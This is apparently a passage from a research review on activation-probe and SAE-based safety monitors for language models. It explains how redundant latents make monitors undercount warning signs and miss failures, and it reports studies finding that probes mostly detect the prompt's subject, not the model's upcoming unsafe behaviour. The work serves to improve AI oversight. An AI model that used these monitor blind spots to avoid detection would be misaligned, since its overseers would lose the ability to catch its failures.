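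Zhang and Wang give an example from an SAE trained on Pythia-160M, a small language model. One latent is active on "the", and another on possessives such as "whose". In their sample, the first was active 316 times and the second 57 times. Both were active together only seven times, or 1.9% of the 366 occasions when at least one was active, so their activity would show almost no correlation. Yet the two latents' decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74. When Zhang and Wang added each direction to the model's activations in the same set of sentences, the effects on the model's output had a similarity of 0.94.

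Across several hundred SAEs, an average of 21.5% of the pairs of latents with similar decoder directions were active in largely separate places. Redundancy was more common among the latents that account for most of the activity, the ones a designer is most likely to use.

Suppose one concept is present in 100 failures, and ten latents are each active in a different ten of them. Removing one latent loses at most ten detections, so all ten latents get low scores. Retraining the monitor without that latent doesn't help, because the other nine are inactive in those ten failures. The concept may be the best warning sign, but it appears in the ranking as ten minor signals. If no failure in the training data activates one of the ten latents, training also won't teach the monitor to treat that latent as a warning sign, and the monitor may miss later failures that activate it.

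Comparing decoder directions would find these latents, and ablating them as a group would measure their combined importance. The right similarity cut-off for grouping them is uncertain. At a cosine similarity of 0.7, only about half of one direction's squared length lies along the other, so two such latents may differ in ways that matter to a monitor. Zhang and Wang checked their measure by comparing written explanations of the latents. Latents with more similar directions tended to have more similar explanations, but the rank correlation was only 0.42.

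### The situation and the coming action

Even a well-chosen set of latents may reflect the text the model has just read more than what the model is about to do. The top latents in Tatsat and Shater's tool monitor have automatic labels such as "numerical values, sequences" and "legal and formal language". A probe could use these latents to recognise the kind of request that usually calls for a tool, without detecting any decision to use one.

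Fomin, David and LeVi tested this distinction in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B the beginning of an unsafe response and trained probes on its activations at the last token. The probes identified the subject area of the prompt almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for predicting the model's future behaviour reached 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome.

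The gap between 0.999 and 0.801 is not conclusive on its own, because the subject is already in the text, while the model's behaviour may still depend on chance. The transfer results are stronger evidence. When Fomin and colleagues trained a probe on one subject area and tested it on another, it gave no improvement for five of the six pairs. A probe that detected a general intention to continue the unsafe response should have worked on the other subject areas too.

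A second test used a direction that separated the activations of a fine-tuned Qwen model from those of the original with an AUROC of 1.000. But as an alarm, it never crossed its threshold in 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe response.

A third test compared two scenarios that began with the same text. The model's states were indistinguishable until the first word that differed. This is expected because a language model computes its activations from the text so far. Gao makes the general point that activations cannot contain information about the future that is absent from everything the model has received. A probe may still need less data or computation than a monitor that reads the text to extract the information the model has received.

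ForeSight's results partly fit this explanation. Its false alarms included safe or evasive answers to sensitive prompts, which Wang and colleagues attribute to activations that reflect the risk in the prompt. But the monitor was more accurate after the first token of the response than before it, so that token added information the monitor did not get from the prompt, perhaps because many refusals begin the same way.

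A designer can separate what a probe detects about the prompt from what it detects about the response by sampling several responses to each prompt and calculating the AUROC within each prompt, as Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did within each task. A probe that reads the activations before the first token scores exactly 0.5 on this measure, as does a monitor that reads only a task label.
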